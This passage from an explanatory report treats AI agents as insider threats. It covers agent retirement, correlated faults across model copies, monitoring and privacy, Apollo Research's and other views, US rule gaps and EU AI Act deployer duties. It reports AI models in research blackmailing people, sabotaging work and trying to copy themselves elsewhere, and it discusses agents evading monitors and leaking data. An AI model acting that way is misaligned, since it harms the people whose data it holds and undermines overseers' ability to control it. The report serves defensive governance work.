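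The company should therefore treat each of these changes as a new appointment, repeating the tests and reviewing the agent's access. It should also keep incident records for each model and set of instructions, so that renaming an agent doesn't clear its record. Apollo Research similarly wants agencies to check a model's reliability throughout its use, not only at purchase.

Retiring an agent is simpler in some ways than handling an employee's departure, because the company can delete the agent's memory, while a former employee still remembers what they read. Before deleting it, the company has to copy anything that an investigation might need. It also has to find forgotten scheduled tasks and confirm that somebody else can run whatever the agent maintained, which the software engineer's employer failed to do. An agent is unlikely to resent its dismissal for months, but the company should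 still keep the retirement plan out of any mailbox the agent can read.

### What makes agents harder or easier to control

Copies of a model share its faults. If each of 50 employees has an independent 1% chance of being willing to steal data, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them is, but that person would almost certainly have honest colleagues. If a company instead runs 50 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of the same fault, there is a 99% chance that no copy has it and a 1% chance that all 50 do. If all 50 have it, dividing duties between copies or asking them to report each other would achieve very little.

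Agents also act much faster than staff, as OpenAI's responders found on 19 July. A penalty that would frighten an employee may not deter an agent.

On the other hand, an agent leaves a fuller record than an employee does. In the Carnegie Mellon cases, insiders took data out on paper in 80 incidents and by word of mouth in 42. An office agent can't carry a printout home or talk to someone in person, so unless it persuades a person to help, everything it leaks has to pass through a tool that the company can monitor.

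The company can also stop an agent at any time without a hearing or a notice period. With staff, employers have to consider consent to background checks, the fairness of monitoring and its effect on morale. Gardner and colleagues warn employers not to monitor a worker's private communications with doctors or lawyers, and tell US agencies not to target an employee's email because the employee reported wrongdoing.

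Some of these limits also apply when an agent works for staff. If an employee asks the email-and-files agent to find a letter from a clinic or help draft a complaint about a manager, the agent's log will contain the employee's health information or the complaint. The agent has no privacy to protect, but the employee does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to collect personal data for a specific purpose and to collect no more than they need. A company that records every tool call to catch its agent misbehaving therefore needs rules about who may open the log, and shouldn't use it to check how often an employee sees a doctor.

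### Is the risk the same as the human kind?

Apollo Research's memorandum argues that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind, because an insider needs authorised access and the ability to take harmful actions, and models now have both. The US defence department runs models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Apollo Research acknowledges that this doesn't necessarily mean deployed models will do the same.

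The claim is right about the damage, since a leaked salary table does the same harm whether a person or an AI agent sent it, but it is much less convincing about causes and remedies. The memorandum itself recommends repeated adversarial testing and controls that hold even if a model evades its monitors. It also suggests that the risk from AI may currently be higher, because working programmes exist only for people. If an agency added its AI agents to its staff programme, most of the programme's background checks and interviews would be useless for them.

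In *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Much of the evidence supports this. The flaws in OpenAI's package store and the exposed Hugging Face credentials existed before the agents found them. Even security executives who call agents insiders mostly propose familiar controls. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, for example, recommends least privilege, temporary access and behavioural analytics. CISA and its partners also advise organisations to manage agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks.

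An agent that works with Tom's permissions inherits any problems with them. The email-and-files agent instead has its own identity, and the company created a new risk when its IT department gave the agent access to every mailbox, which perhaps no employee had before.

The inheritance view also leaves out what the agent does with its access. A human assistant might have read Johnson's emails for years without threatening him. An agent given the same mailbox has the same permissions, but it may respond to a goal conflict with blackmail. Correcting old permissions is probably still the best first step, because it reduces the risk from staff, agents and thieves, but it can't remove the risk from access that the agent needs.

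*Agentic misalignment* (2025), by lawyers at DLA Piper, objects to treating agents as people at all. It argues that language models are statistical tools without intent, and that a ban is just one more influence on their output. This fits the finding that direct bans reduced blackmail without ending it. The paper recommends need-to-know access, human approval for irreversible actions and great care with open-ended goals. Its claim that a model cannot distinguish text about an action from the action's real consequences goes beyond the evidence, since one of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. A company doesn't need to settle what a model understands, because tests can show which conditions make misuse more likely.

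### The gap in US rules

Apollo Research identifies three sets of US rules that define insiders as people. Section 951 of the 2017 defence authorisation act and Defense Department Instruction 5205.16 refer to "a person". The rules for contractors that handle classified information define an insider as "personnel".

Because of this gap, an insider-threat programme that has a duty to investigate a cleared employee who starts copying files outside their work may have no mandate to investigate an agent that does the same. The alert may instead go to an IT team that treats it as a software fault, much as OpenAI's staff did on 5 July.

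Changing "person" to "person or AI system" would give the programme a mandate to cover AI systems but no way to assess them, because guidelines for judging an applicant's character or debts don't help in evaluating a model. Apollo Research therefore wants separate rules for AI that would define which behaviours disqualify a model from access, require continuous monitoring, and set procedures for containing a model and revoking its permissions.

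US agencies have started to offer advice on part of this. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency have listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents involving rogue AI agents.

### What the law asks of organisations that deploy agents

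The EU's AI Act has the most specific duties, but they depend on what a system is used for, not on how much it can access. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, lists employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An agent that files email probably isn't high-risk, even if it can read every mailbox in the company, but it probably would be if the personnel office used it to help decide whom to hire.

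The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the duties that the EU AI Act places on organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee each system, monitor how it works and report risks and incidents. They must also keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace.

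These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed them:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for employment decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley gives a later date, August 2030, for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The main reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

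New chatbots have had to disclose that they are AI since August 2026, and the GDPR already covers any personal data in an agent's logs. An organisation may also be liable under ordinary law for harm that its agent causes. CISA's guidance on agents, like the ten practices for incidents, is not legally binding.

The act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short to catch misuse. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident about seven months later, when a company that kept logs only for the minimum period would already have deleted the evidence. But a company can't simply keep everything for years, because the act makes the retention period subject to data-protection law (text reproduced by activeMind.legal). The minimum also applies only to logs the company controls, and a company that rents a closed model often doesn't control the full reasoning trace.

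Logs also do little good if nobody reads them. In an analysis of the Anthropic incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations to decide who reviews the logs, how often and what triggers an escalation. It also suggests asking whether contracts require model providers and testing companies to report incidents that reach the organisation's systems.

Companies need similar proof of oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says a company should be able to name the reviewer and show what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It warns that an organisational chart is not enough. For the email-and-files agent, that could mean naming the security employee on each shift who may suspend it, and recording each suspension.
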